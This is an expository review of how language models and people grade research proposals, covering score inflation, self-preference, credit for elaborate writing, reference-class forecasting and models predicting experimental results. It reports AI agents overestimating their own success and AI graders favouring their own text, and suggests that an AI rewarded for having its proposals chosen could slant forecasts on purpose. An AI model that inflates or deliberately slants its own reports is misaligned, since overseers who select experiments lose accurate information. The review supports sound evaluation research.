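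The automated system that Si and colleagues built could fairly easily test how near and far analogies affect research ideas. An experimenter could give the same model near sources for one batch of ideas and far sources for another, run all the ideas as experiments, and compare the average, the spread and the best results. Experts could score the ideas beforehand, some with the results of similar past experiments and some without, to measure how accurately they grade each kind of idea. The main difficulty would be ensuring that the coding model implemented unusual ideas as reliably as familiar ones, since otherwise far sources would look worse than they are.

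## Language models grading their own proposals

A laboratory that generates thousands of proposals can't have experts read them all, so it will probably use a language model to score them, often the one that wrote them. This model may score everything too high, score its own text above others', reward confident or elaborate writing, or fail to tell good ideas from bad ones. Calling all of these errors over-optimism obscures the fact that they affect selection differently and that fixing one can leave the others in place.

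### Scores that are too high throughout

Language models' scores for conference papers can be compared directly with human scores, because people have already scored the papers on the same scale. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers gave submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, an average of 4.3. GPT-5 averaged 6.8, and a Llama model and a Qwen model each averaged 7.9. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar gap, with averages of 7.3 from a GPT model, 6.1 from Claude and 4.3 from people.

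Some models grade much less generously. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared human reviews of 300 ICLR submissions with reviews by three models. Gemini gave generous scores, even to some rejected papers. The OpenAI and Claude models scored rejected papers and ordinary accepted papers much as people did, but scored the best papers, those chosen for talks, lower than people did. A laboratory therefore has to measure its own grader's error and can't use a correction worked out for another model.

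Careful instructions may help language models grade better. The organizers of Agents4Science, a conference for AI-written papers, tuned their prompt for three AI reviewers on past ICLR papers with known human scores. Human experts then reviewed the 79 submissions that the AI reviewers had scored highest. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.91 points on average and Claude Sonnet 4's by 1.09. These are absolute differences, so they don't show whether the models were too generous or too harsh.

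Models also overestimate their own chances of success on tasks where a test determines whether they succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some AI agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on 22% of tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read the description of a command-line task and estimated their chance of completing it. The table shows how many percentage points the average prediction was above the true success rate.

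| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |

Each model's error was nearly the same on both benchmarks, so subtracting the error measured on one would have corrected most of the error on the other.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model it tested overestimated its success rate, but most were still better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could do from those they couldn't.

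### Preference for the model's own text

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that models favored their own summaries of news articles. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so later studies, such as *Beyond the Surface* (2025), compared the preference with independent judgments of quality.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this is still not enough. A model that got a question wrong is likely to misjudge other answers to it too, whoever wrote them. They therefore took questions that a model had got wrong and compared two probabilities:

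own-text preference = P(model votes for its own worse answer) − P(model votes for another model's worse answer)

Each model chose between a better answer and a weaker one, which was either its own or another model's. The better answer was the same in both cases. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answer with a probability of 62%, 19 points higher than for other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probability was 36% and the difference was only 0.3 points. GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own weaker news summaries than for other models'.

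Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, using 37,448 comparisons. About 90% of the apparent self-preference came from ordinary difficulty judging hard questions. The rest seems to be real, at least in some models. But the models tested are several generations old, and they compared answers and summaries, not research proposals.

The evidence on research writing concerns AI text in general. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers scored AI-written papers 0.14 to 0.33 points above matching human-written ones. Two people compared the papers in each of the 15 pairs with the largest gaps. They preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 verdicts and the AI paper in 10. This suggests that the AI reviewers were wrong about these pairs, but errors were also most likely in these pairs because they had the largest gaps.

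Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, found a larger gap in novelty ratings. They gave 26 models the puzzles behind recent preprints and asked them for hypotheses. Two AI graders then rated the novelty of these hypotheses and the preprint authors' own from 1 to 9. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses 7.30 and the preprint authors' 6.20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. No independent experts compared the two kinds without knowing their source, so some of the gap could reflect a real difference in novelty.

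### Credit for elaborate writing

An experimenter can measure the effect of writing by keeping an idea fixed and changing the text. In *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote ideas as short cards and then expanded the same ideas into detailed plans. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored both versions. The table averages the two graders' scores for ideas that a group of agents developed together.

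| Score | Short card | Detailed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness (1–5) | 3.79 | 4.08 |
| Proposal quality (0–100) | 79.4 | 82.2 |
| Novelty compared with the literature (0–100) | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| Contribution (1–5) | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Importance (1–5) | 3.72 | 3.52 |

Adding detail raised the scores for soundness, quality and novelty, but not for contribution or importance. Some of the increase may be deserved, since the agents did more reading as they expanded a card, and a plan that states its assumptions is easier to trust. But if a laboratory compared one group's cards with another's plans, the difference in scores would partly reflect how much each group had written.

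*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) describes a similar test in which the same research ideas were written in different styles. Style had its largest effects on scores for clarity and feasibility. The effect on clarity is reasonable, but feasibility scores shouldn't change, because rewording a method doesn't make it easier to carry out.

People also tend to favor longer proposals. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists compared pairs of AI-generated ideas without knowing which systems had produced them. When the two systems were about equally strong, the experts preferred the longer proposal in 53% to 59% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. AI graders preferred it in 51% to 62%.

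### Telling good ideas from bad ones

The evidence on how well models distinguish good proposals from bad ones is mixed. Bao and colleagues had 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists who judged AI-generated hypotheses about their own papers. They gave three models the same instructions, and no model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any criterion. The models rated almost everything in the upper middle of the 1-to-9 scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation by only 0.33.

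Newer models seem to be better graders. In the *InsightPro* study, three experts scored 72 ideas, and their scores correlated at 0.57 with each other and at 0.59 with GPT-6 Astra's. The weakest of the five AI graders had a correlation of 0.43 with the experts. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that two experts' scores correlated at 0.56 with each other, and that the three best AI graders' scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average.

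The *IdeaScientist* comparison slightly flatters the models, because an average of two people is less noisy than one person. If the experts were equally reliable and made independent errors, a third expert of the same standard would correlate with their average at

0.56 × √(2 / (1 + 0.56)) ≈ 0.63

The models fall a little short of this, but they did much better than those in the study by Bao and colleagues, probably in part because they are stronger models. Each scientist in that study also rated only five hypotheses about one paper, so differences in how harshly people score would have lowered the correlations.

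A model could agree with experts and still be an inaccurate grader, because the experts' own scores for ideas on paper barely predicted how those ideas scored after someone had carried them out.

Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, used later research as the standard instead. Llama-3.3-70B proposed 200 ideas on ten AI topics, one of which was alignment and safety. For half of them it could search papers published before June 2023, and for the other half it received only the topic. Jiang then looked for similar papers from the next 30 months and gave each idea the score of its most successful match:

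score = 0.6 × (citations, rescaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 × (1 if published at a leading conference, otherwise 0)

An idea with no match scored 0. A different model, Qwen3-32B, graded the ideas from 1 to 10 without seeing what came later.

| | With literature search | Topic only |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that matched a later paper | 81% | 42% |
| Average score from later papers | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Overall grade | 7.44 | 7.40 |
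| Grade for novelty | 6.68 | 7.11 |
| Grade for feasibility | 7.68 | 7.09 |

The two sets of ideas received nearly the same overall grades, although one set scored 2.5 times as high as the other. Among the ideas based on a literature search, the score correlated at 0.25 with the feasibility grade, −0.29 with the novelty grade, and about zero with the overall grade. One topic-only idea, a game-theoretic framework for aligning multi-agent systems, received 8 out of 10 and matched nothing.

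Part of the negative correlation with novelty comes from the method. An idea unlike anything researchers later published scores 0 even if it is excellent, so unusual ideas are bound to do worse. Jiang's results show that a high novelty grade does not indicate that researchers will take up an idea, but they are weaker evidence that the novel ideas were bad.

### How each error changes the selection

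Suppose a laboratory tests every idea that scores at least 6. The table shows how two kinds of bonus change the scores of four hypothetical ideas.

| Idea | Source | True quality | Score with 2 added to every idea | Score with 2 added to far ideas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Near | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| B | Near | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| C | Far | 5.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| D | Far | 4.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

An accurate grader would pass A and B. Adding 2 to every score keeps the ideas in the right order but passes all four. In a larger pool with a mean quality of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the same bonus would raise the share of ideas that pass from 16% to 84% and lower their average quality from 6.5 to 5.3. A laboratory that tests only its top few ideas can ignore a constant bonus, and one that uses a threshold can raise the threshold once the size of the bonus is known.

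Score inflation isn't always constant in practice. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) grouped conference papers by one human reviewer's rating and compared the remaining human reviews with fully AI-generated ones. The AI reviews gave higher scores in every group, but their scores hardly rose from the weak papers to the strong ones. The weak papers' scores were therefore inflated most, and raising the threshold would not reliably separate them from the strong papers.

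A bonus for unfamiliar ideas distorts rankings much more when the pool mixes near and far ideas than when all the ideas are about equally far. In the last column, C overtakes A for first place, and even D beats B. The laboratory might then see its grader repeatedly choose far ideas and conclude that far sources work well. A simple precaution is to rank near and far proposals separately and test the best of each.

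Nobody seems to have measured whether proposals drawn from far analogies receive this bonus. Jiang's results make that plausible, because the less grounded ideas received higher grades for novelty and expected impact. Their overall grades were not higher, though, so the danger is greatest for a laboratory that selects on novelty. Human graders may err toward familiar ideas instead. Bao and colleagues surveyed scientists and found them more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, even though they rated those hypotheses less novel.

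A model's preference for its own text doesn't change the ranking if one model wrote every proposal and the preference raises every score equally. It matters when proposals from different models, or from models and people, compete. Rewarding elaborate writing can change the order within any pool. It could also favor far analogies, because a proposal that borrows from auditing or immunology has more to explain and may be longer.

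Weak discrimination, meaning a poor ability to tell good proposals from bad ones, is the hardest grading error to correct because there is no consistent bias to subtract. Under the earlier selection formula, it also favors near sources when far ideas are worse on average.

### What the remedies fix

Using a grader from another model family is meant to prevent self-preference. The *IdeaScientist* study measured how much more highly each grader rated its own family's proposals than other graders did. The excess was negligible for Qwen3.6-27B and larger for Claude 4.8, so this precaution matters more for some models than others. Using a different family doesn't fix the other grading errors. Jiang had a Qwen model grade a Llama model's ideas to avoid self-preference, and the grades still didn't separate the two sets.

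Adding more AI graders helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Stop Automating Peer Review*, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores. If every AI reviewer had these correlations, the average of k of them would correlate with human scores at

0.15 × √(k / (1 + 0.49(k − 1)))

Averaging two reviewers would reach 0.17, and averaging an unlimited number would reach only 0.21. The reviewers evidently share preferences that people don't have, and averaging can't remove them.

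In pairwise comparison, the grader picks the better of two proposals. This cancels any bonus that both receive, and it helps when scores bunch together. For example, Choi and Song could learn almost nothing from their grader's validity scores, because the averages under all four conditions were between 4.97 and 5.00 out of 5. When Bao and colleagues worked out preferences from separate scores, AI graders agreed with scientists at a rate close to chance. Direct comparison raised agreement to between 53% and 61%, but the graders' choices shifted when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

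In *Ideation Arena*, 14 AI graders agreed with the experts about which idea was better overall 60% to 73% of the time. They agreed least about feasibility, at 55% to 65%. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI graders can't yet replace experts, although the experts agreed with one another only 57% of the time. Comparing ideas in pairs also doesn't remove the bonus for unfamiliarity whenever one idea comes from a far analogy and the other from a near one.

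A literature search gives the grader facts about earlier work. Zhao and colleagues built a tool that splits a claim of novelty into its problem, mechanism, main insight and area of application, and compares each part with earlier papers. Comparing each part separately should suit proposals drawn from distant fields, because a mechanism borrowed from another field may already exist in the target field under a different name.

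A search can reveal that an idea is old, but it doesn't show whether a new one will work. The measured benefits of searching are also modest. In the study by Bao and colleagues, the grader that searched the web had the highest correlations with scientists' judgments, but none exceeded 0.35. Its scores correctly predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist had found more novel only 43% of the time. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, combining a search with a tool for separating style from content cut the measured sensitivity to style from 0.566 to 0.280, but raised the measured sensitivity to substance only from 0.504 to 0.560.

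Hiding who wrote a proposal may matter more than having a different model grade it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, so that style couldn't reveal the author. When the models didn't know whose selection they were judging, self-preference disappeared. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. A fresh copy of the proposing model may therefore be an acceptable grader if nothing tells it that the proposal is its own, though it might still recognize its own style in a full proposal.

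Kaddour and colleagues found that agents tended to predict their success better before starting a task than when reviewing their finished work, though the difference was not always significant. The agents' estimates were closest to the true success rate when they were asked to look for bugs. A grader told to look for reasons a proposal will fail might improve in the same way, but those experiments were about completing tasks, not choosing research ideas.

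Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the scientists' preferences. Given pairs of biology hypotheses, the model predicted which one a scientist would rate higher 69% of the time for novelty, 67% for the probability of being true and 62% for feasibility. Independent reviewers at scientific conferences agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. This is the best evidence that training can make a model better at telling stronger ideas from weaker ones, but the model learned to predict how experts rate a written idea. Nobody gave the model or the scientists the results of similar ideas that others had already tried.

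## People judging proposals by comparison with similar past cases

The case for showing judges the results of similar attempts comes from research on forecasting. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management researcher Dan Lovallo argued that people tend to treat each decision as unique and neglect statistics on past cases. Someone who takes this "inside view" studies the plan and forecasts by imagining the steps to completion. The alternative is to take the "outside view", which means ignoring most of the plan's details and looking at how similar projects turned out.

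*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's favorite example, in which Kahneman joined a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members' estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought his own team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took eight years, and the curriculum was hardly ever used.

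The expert already knew all this when he wrote down his first estimate. Gick and Holyoak's students also remembered the general's story without applying it to the tumour, but the expert's cases were near ones. People apparently need prompting to use near cases when they judge, even though near cases come to mind fairly easily when they look for ideas. The expert's story isn't evidence that the method is accurate. Kahneman wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the close match between forecast and result was "surely a fluke".

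### From a class of cases to a forecast

Reference-class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. A reference class is a set of similar past cases whose results serve as the starting forecast for a new one. The class must be large enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for the cases to be comparable. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric scheme, gives 20 to 30 projects as the usual minimum.

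The forecaster then lists the results and looks at how they are distributed. For the British government, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi compared the final costs of completed transport projects, including 172 road projects, with their budgets. Their table shows how much a planner should add to a new budget, depending on the risk of overspending that the funder will accept.

| Accepted risk of going over budget | Roads | Rail |
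|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% |

The first project to use these figures was a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Based on the rail figures, the project needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of avoiding an overrun and £400 million for an 80% chance.

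The last step is to adjust for the case at hand. The forecaster makes an ordinary estimate, then moves it towards the class average by an amount that depends on how reliable such estimates have been:

forecast = class average + r × (estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past estimates and results. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) gives the example of a planner who expects a railway to cost $4 billion, when similar railways have cost $7 billion on average. If r is 0.6, the forecast is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7), or $5.2 billion. If r were 0, the planner's estimate would carry no information, so the forecast would be $7 billion.

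This adjustment is equivalent to the selection formula μ + ρσz if the estimates are as spread out as the results, where μ is the average for the reference class. It pulls all proposals that share a class and an r towards the same average by the same proportion, so it can't change their order. It helps a laboratory decide whether any of them is worth testing, but it doesn't help it choose between them.

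This correction can change the ranking of proposals when they belong to different classes. Suppose r is 0.5 for two hypothetical training methods, A and B. A grader expects A to close 60% of the gap to a perfect safety score and B to close 50%. If methods like A have closed 20% on average and methods like B 40%, the forecasts are 40% for A and 45% for B, so B should go first. The correction would matter most in a pool that contains several classes with different records, as a mix of proposals from near and far sources probably does.

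The method also works whether estimates are too optimistic by mistake or by design, because the grader only needs to know how far off past estimates were. Cities that compete for rail funding gain by understating costs. In a study of 234 transport projects, people named deliberately slanted forecasts as a main cause of error for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. An AI system rewarded when a laboratory picks its proposals would have a similar incentive.

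### Do such forecasts do better?

Flyvbjerg describes an early test with students about to start college. On average, they expected to do better than 84% of their classmates. A second group first answered questions about their own and their classmates' entrance scores, and their expectations were 20% lower. This group was still overconfident, even though the questions had brought the relevant facts to mind.

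*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) reports a more formal test, in which experts predicted the decisions that people made in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. For other forecasts, experts listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each was to the new one, and matched each past outcome to one of the new conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then derived forecasts from their answers, and these were right 46% of the time.

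Accuracy reached 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience with the closest. This is encouraging for near cases, but those experts may also have known more about the conflict or been given one that was easier to predict. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the same conflicts to people without such analogies and experience. Letting the experts collaborate did not help.

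Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, studied which past cases to use and how to combine them. In a study of private-equity investments, using a whole reference class worked better than using a few cases the decision maker already knew. In a second study, of film revenues, "similarity-based forecasting", which combines a reference class with attention to the most similar cases, produced better forecasts than regression models.

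McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes what seems to be a similar private-equity exercise. The investors traced one deal from start to finish and expected a return of about 50%. They then filled in a table of comparable deals and found that their forecast was more than double the return on the most similar ones. This gave them good reason to doubt the forecast, but the article doesn't report the deal's eventual return, so they could have been right. The article also claims that using "the correct reference class" can reduce error by up to 70%, but that assumes the forecaster has chosen the correct class, which they can't be sure of beforehand.

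A simple way to weight cases by similarity is

forecast = Σ sᵢyᵢ / Σ sᵢ

where yᵢ is the result of past case i and sᵢ is its similarity to the new one. Imagine that five earlier methods closed 50%, 40%, 20%, 10% and 0% of a safety gap, and that their similarities to a new proposal are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The plain average is 24%, but the weighted forecast is 35%, because the two most similar methods did well.

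Weighting cases by similarity makes the forecast more specific but bases it on fewer cases. The effective number of cases is (Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ², or about 3.6 here instead of 5. If the similarity ratings reflect shared vocabulary rather than shared causes, weighting reduces the effective number of cases without improving the forecast.

### What designers use near cases for

None of these tests involved criticizing a new idea, which is a large part of grading. Some evidence on criticism comes from seven filmed meetings of a team at a medical-plastics company. Researchers found 102 analogies in about nine hours of film. They classed an analogy as near if its source was another medical-plastics product and far if it came from elsewhere, such as zippers or milk containers, and they recorded each analogy's purpose. The counts in the table are inferred from the published test statistics.

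| Purpose | Near | Far | Share far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a problem in a design | 24 | 4 | 14% |
| Solving a problem | 23 | 18 | 44% |
| Explaining a design to colleagues | 9 | 24 | 73% |

The pattern looks very similar to the two-part rule. The designers nearly always drew on products like their own to predict what would go wrong, but used much more distant analogies when they needed a solution.

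However, the table shows only what the designers did. Nobody checked whether the problems they spotted were real or whether far analogies would have revealed others. Near cases may also dominate criticism simply because they come to mind more easily. The designers used far analogies less when discussing a prototype than when discussing an idea without one. If most of the criticism was directed at prototypes, that could explain part of the difference. And this was one team of five core members, whose analogies were hardly independent of each other.

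The team didn't always need a near case to criticize an idea. They wanted a foldable chute that was firm enough to carry liquid and would later dissolve in water. Somebody suggested the material of Venetian blinds, which is stiff and folds up small. A colleague pointed out that the blinds are made of steel, and the team moved on. Steel doesn't dissolve in water, so the design's requirements were enough to rule the idea out. A grader should therefore check a proposal against the facts of the problem before comparing it with anything else.

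### Experts close to a proposal and far from it

A judge's own work can also be near to or far from a proposal. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied a grant competition on hormone-related diseases at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10 for likely impact without knowing who had written them. They based the distance between an evaluator and a proposal on the cosine between the proposal's subject keywords and those of the evaluator's own papers.

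Evaluators who worked closer to a proposal's topic gave it lower scores. The farthest evaluators scored proposals 0.86 points higher than the closest (95% interval about 0.2 to 1.5). Because evaluators were assigned at random, the difference must come from them, not the proposals. Boudreau and colleagues think close experts notice more of a proposal's flaws, while anyone can see its merits.

That fits the idea that near knowledge helps with criticism, but a lower score isn't necessarily more accurate, and nobody knew the proposals' true quality. Boudreau and colleagues also describe a study by Li of grant committees at the US National Institutes of Health that comes closer to measuring accuracy. Committees were more likely to fund proposals that cited their members, and their decisions on those proposals also agreed better with a citation-based measure of quality. Familiarity may therefore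 make judges both biased and better informed. In Li's study the bias favored familiar work, but the committees knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals together.

The novelty result is more worrying for the two-part rule. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. In the 689 evaluations with enough background data, going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by an estimated 2.67 points (95% interval about 1.4 to 3.9), roughly one standard deviation. Scores rose with novelty at first, and most of the fall came in the most novel fifth.

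A proposal drawn from a far source would probably land in that fifth, because far analogies tend to pair subjects that have not been paired before. Close and distant experts applied about the same penalty, so choosing different evaluators would not have solved the problem. Evaluators also did not disagree more about novel proposals, and the scores showed no sign of the wider variation in quality that supporters of far sources hope for in novel ideas.

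The novel proposals may have been worse. Nobody can assign novelty at random, so the researchers couldn't rule this out, even though they controlled for each proposal's topic and length and its authors' publication records. The evaluators also judged from their own knowledge, without a table of past results, so a grader with a reference class might judge unusual proposals better or worse than they did. The OpenIDEO panel, for comparison, did not clearly penalize novelty.

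### Circus performers and their managers

According to Wharton's *Funded Phd Research*, Justin Berg measured accuracy directly by asking 339 circus professionals to forecast how new acts would do and comparing their forecasts with the reactions of 13,248 audience members. The professionals included performers who created acts, managers who chose them, and people who did both.

Circus creators forecast the success of other people's new acts more accurately than managers did, but they overrated their own. The Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* reports that managers did no better than people from outside the circus, and that people who were both creators and managers fell in between. The creators' advantage came largely from seeing the value of more unusual acts, according to CU Management's summary.

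Perhaps managers did worse because they compare a new act with what has sold before and miss what is different about it. That would count against using near cases. But creators know at least as many acts as managers do, and know them from performing, so their knowledge of near cases could equally explain why they did better. Creators also spend their days generating ideas, which may make them more open to other people's. Berg did not assign people to their jobs, so performers may differ from managers in other ways too. The finding gives a laboratory a reason to have proposers grade one another's ideas, but it doesn't show which past cases to give them for comparison.

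### When nothing similar has been tried

A new kind of idea may have no good reference class. Flyvbjerg accepts that choosing one is harder for unfamiliar technologies and that the outside view can miss unprecedented results. But he argues that most projects are new only to the people planning them. When a city plans its first metro, for example, many other cities have already built one. Alignment research has fewer such precedents, though a method that hasn't been tried against flattery may already have been tested against deception.

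The forecast can also depend on which class of past cases the forecaster chooses. When an analyst regrouped American transit projects by features such as track length and the share of track underground, the recommended budget increases changed. The auditor-rotation idea could count as a way to reduce flattery, a change in who rates the model, or an idea borrowed from accounting. Each class might have a different success rate, so supporters and critics could each pick the one that favors their view.

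Green and Armstrong later had this kind of trouble themselves when they applied structured analogies to what they called "the global warming alarm movement". Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the general approach but called the execution "disturbingly flawed". Describing the target as an "alarm" seems to bias the comparison, because people asked for similar cases are likely to think of false alarms.

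*The Outside View's Domain* makes fun of the same mistake. In it, Plato argues that life must come from death because waking comes from sleep. When his companion objects that these are different things, Plato accuses him of clinging to the inside view. The paper's point is that an outside view is reliable only to the extent that the cases share causes, so forecasts should become less reliable as the new case's causes differ more from those of past cases.

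McKinsey Quarterly argues that even ground-breaking inventions belong to a class of similar past cases. For example, the music company EMI developed an early CT scanner in the 1970s, but competitors with established sales networks overtook it, and it eventually left the market. Although the scanner was new, other companies had already entered unfamiliar markets without a sales force. It is easy to pick the right class once the result is known, but a grader can still use this approach by splitting a proposal into parts. Nobody may have rotated raters for the reasons auditors are rotated, but developers know what it costs to recruit new raters and how often changes in training data have reduced flattery.

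The second danger is that comparison with near cases penalizes novelty, even when the grader has no prejudice against it. Suppose that past methods have closed 20% of a safety gap on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that a grader expects two new proposals to close 60% each. If r is 0.6 for the first proposal, which is of a familiar kind, and 0.2 for the second, which is of a new kind, the formula gives 44% for the first and 28% for the second. A laboratory that always picks the proposal with the higher forecast will therefore rarely test anything unfamiliar.

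If the low forecast is honest, that may be the right choice for a single experiment. But a forecast should include its uncertainty as well as its middle value. Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended widening the range of possible results to match the class, as well as moving the estimate towards the class average. For a new kind of idea, the grader can use a broader class whose results vary more. After the adjustment, the remaining standard deviation is σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the class. The last column below uses a broader class with the same average and a σ of 30 points, and the chances assume normal distributions.

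| | Familiar kind | New kind, same class | New kind, broader class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| Remaining standard deviation | 16 points | 19.6 points | 29.4 points |
| Chance of closing over 60% | 16% | 5% | 14% |
| Chance of closing over 80% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 3.8% |

With the broader class, the new proposal still has a lower expected result than the familiar one but is about three times as likely to close over 80% of the gap. That probability, shown in the last row, matters to a laboratory that can test many ideas and keep the best. If the broader class had a lower average, say 10%, the new proposal's chance of closing over 80% of the gap would be about 2%, still higher than the familiar one's.

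Widening the range of expected outcomes for a novel proposal is justified only if the broader class of past cases contains large successes. A grader who widens it just to be fair to novelty is guessing. The class also has to include failures, which people recall less readily than successes. For proposals from far sources, a laboratory would itself have to build a record of both, and test some proposals that its grader had rejected. Otherwise the record would contain only the far ideas that resembled earlier successes.

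## Language models forecasting experiments from similar past results

A laboratory can show a language model far more of its past results than any person would read. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether near cases, meaning results from similar past experiments, improve a model's forecasts. They compare the same model with and without these cases, and check its forecasts against measured results instead of experts' opinions.

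### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, had done better on a set of benchmarks. The descriptions of the ideas left out all results. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, or trained it further, on 6,000 pairs with known winners, and used a search agent to find related papers for it to read. The 1,585 test pairs came from papers published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended.

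The full system picked the winner 77% of the time. On language-processing ideas it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for a group of 25 experts. The experts did no better than chance, which fits Si and colleagues' earlier finding that reviewers' scores for untested ideas barely predicted how the ideas turned out.

Wen and colleagues tested how the related papers affected GPT-4.1's accuracy before fine-tuning. The model was right 42.0% of the time with no papers, 38.8% with abstracts and 53.0% with whole papers. Abstracts may not have helped because they mostly state a paper's main claim, while the full text also reports detailed comparisons and weaker results. The 11-point gain from whole papers supports using near cases, but even with them GPT-4.1 did only slightly better than guessing. OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing even with the same search.

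No such comparison exists for the fine-tuned system, so nobody knows how much of its 77% depends on retrieval. Fine-tuning probably contributed more. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model, on about 10,600 pairs from public leaderboards and gave it no papers to read. The best version was right on 67.5% of 1,750 pairs supplied by Wen and colleagues, compared with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 with retrieval but no fine-tuning.

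Fine-tuning also uses past cases, but the model learns from thousands of them instead of looking up the few most like a new proposal. It shows that training on past results improves judgment, but not that the improvement depends on similar results. Mule and colleagues' findings hint that similarity matters. All their training pairs concerned language processing, and their main test used ideas from many of the same leaderboards. One version of the model scored 77% on that test but only 46% on pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules.

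GPT-5, which had no such training, also dropped, from 61% to 46%. So harder questions probably caused about half of the small model's drop, since the second test kept pairs with nearly equal results. The other half suggests that training on past results helps most with problems like those in the training data.

### Hundreds of past experiments in one prompt

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, put the past results directly into the prompt. They had 2,653 records of experiments in nine "environments", each with its own starting model, data, budget and way of measuring success. The experiments had used about 172,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. A forecast has the form

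ĝ = M(E, a, H)

where E is a description of the environment, a is the proposed change, written as code or settings, and H is the list of past records. Each record gives an environment, a change and the measured gain. The model M, usually Claude Opus 5, returns ĝ, the median gain it expects from running the experiment. Nobody trained the model for this task, and leaving H empty gives the comparison without near cases.

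The table shows the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured gains. It is 1 if the two rankings match and about 0 if they are unrelated. The nearest-neighbor column comes from a simple program that uses the median gain of the most similar records as its prediction.

| Environment | Records | No records | Nearest neighbors | Model with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model (OLMo3-100M) | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
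| Training a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Further training on mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Further training on programming | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Making a model generate text faster | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

The average correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.77. This comes close to directly measuring grader accuracy with and without near cases, and near cases clearly helped. The two environments that train an existing model further are probably the most like alignment work. They had the lowest final correlations, but the programming environment improved with only 34 records.

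Records also helped more than a better model or more reasoning. Wang and colleagues tried 13 models on OLMo3-100M, and the weakest with records (0.64) ranked the changes better than the strongest without them (0.62). Raising Claude's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89.

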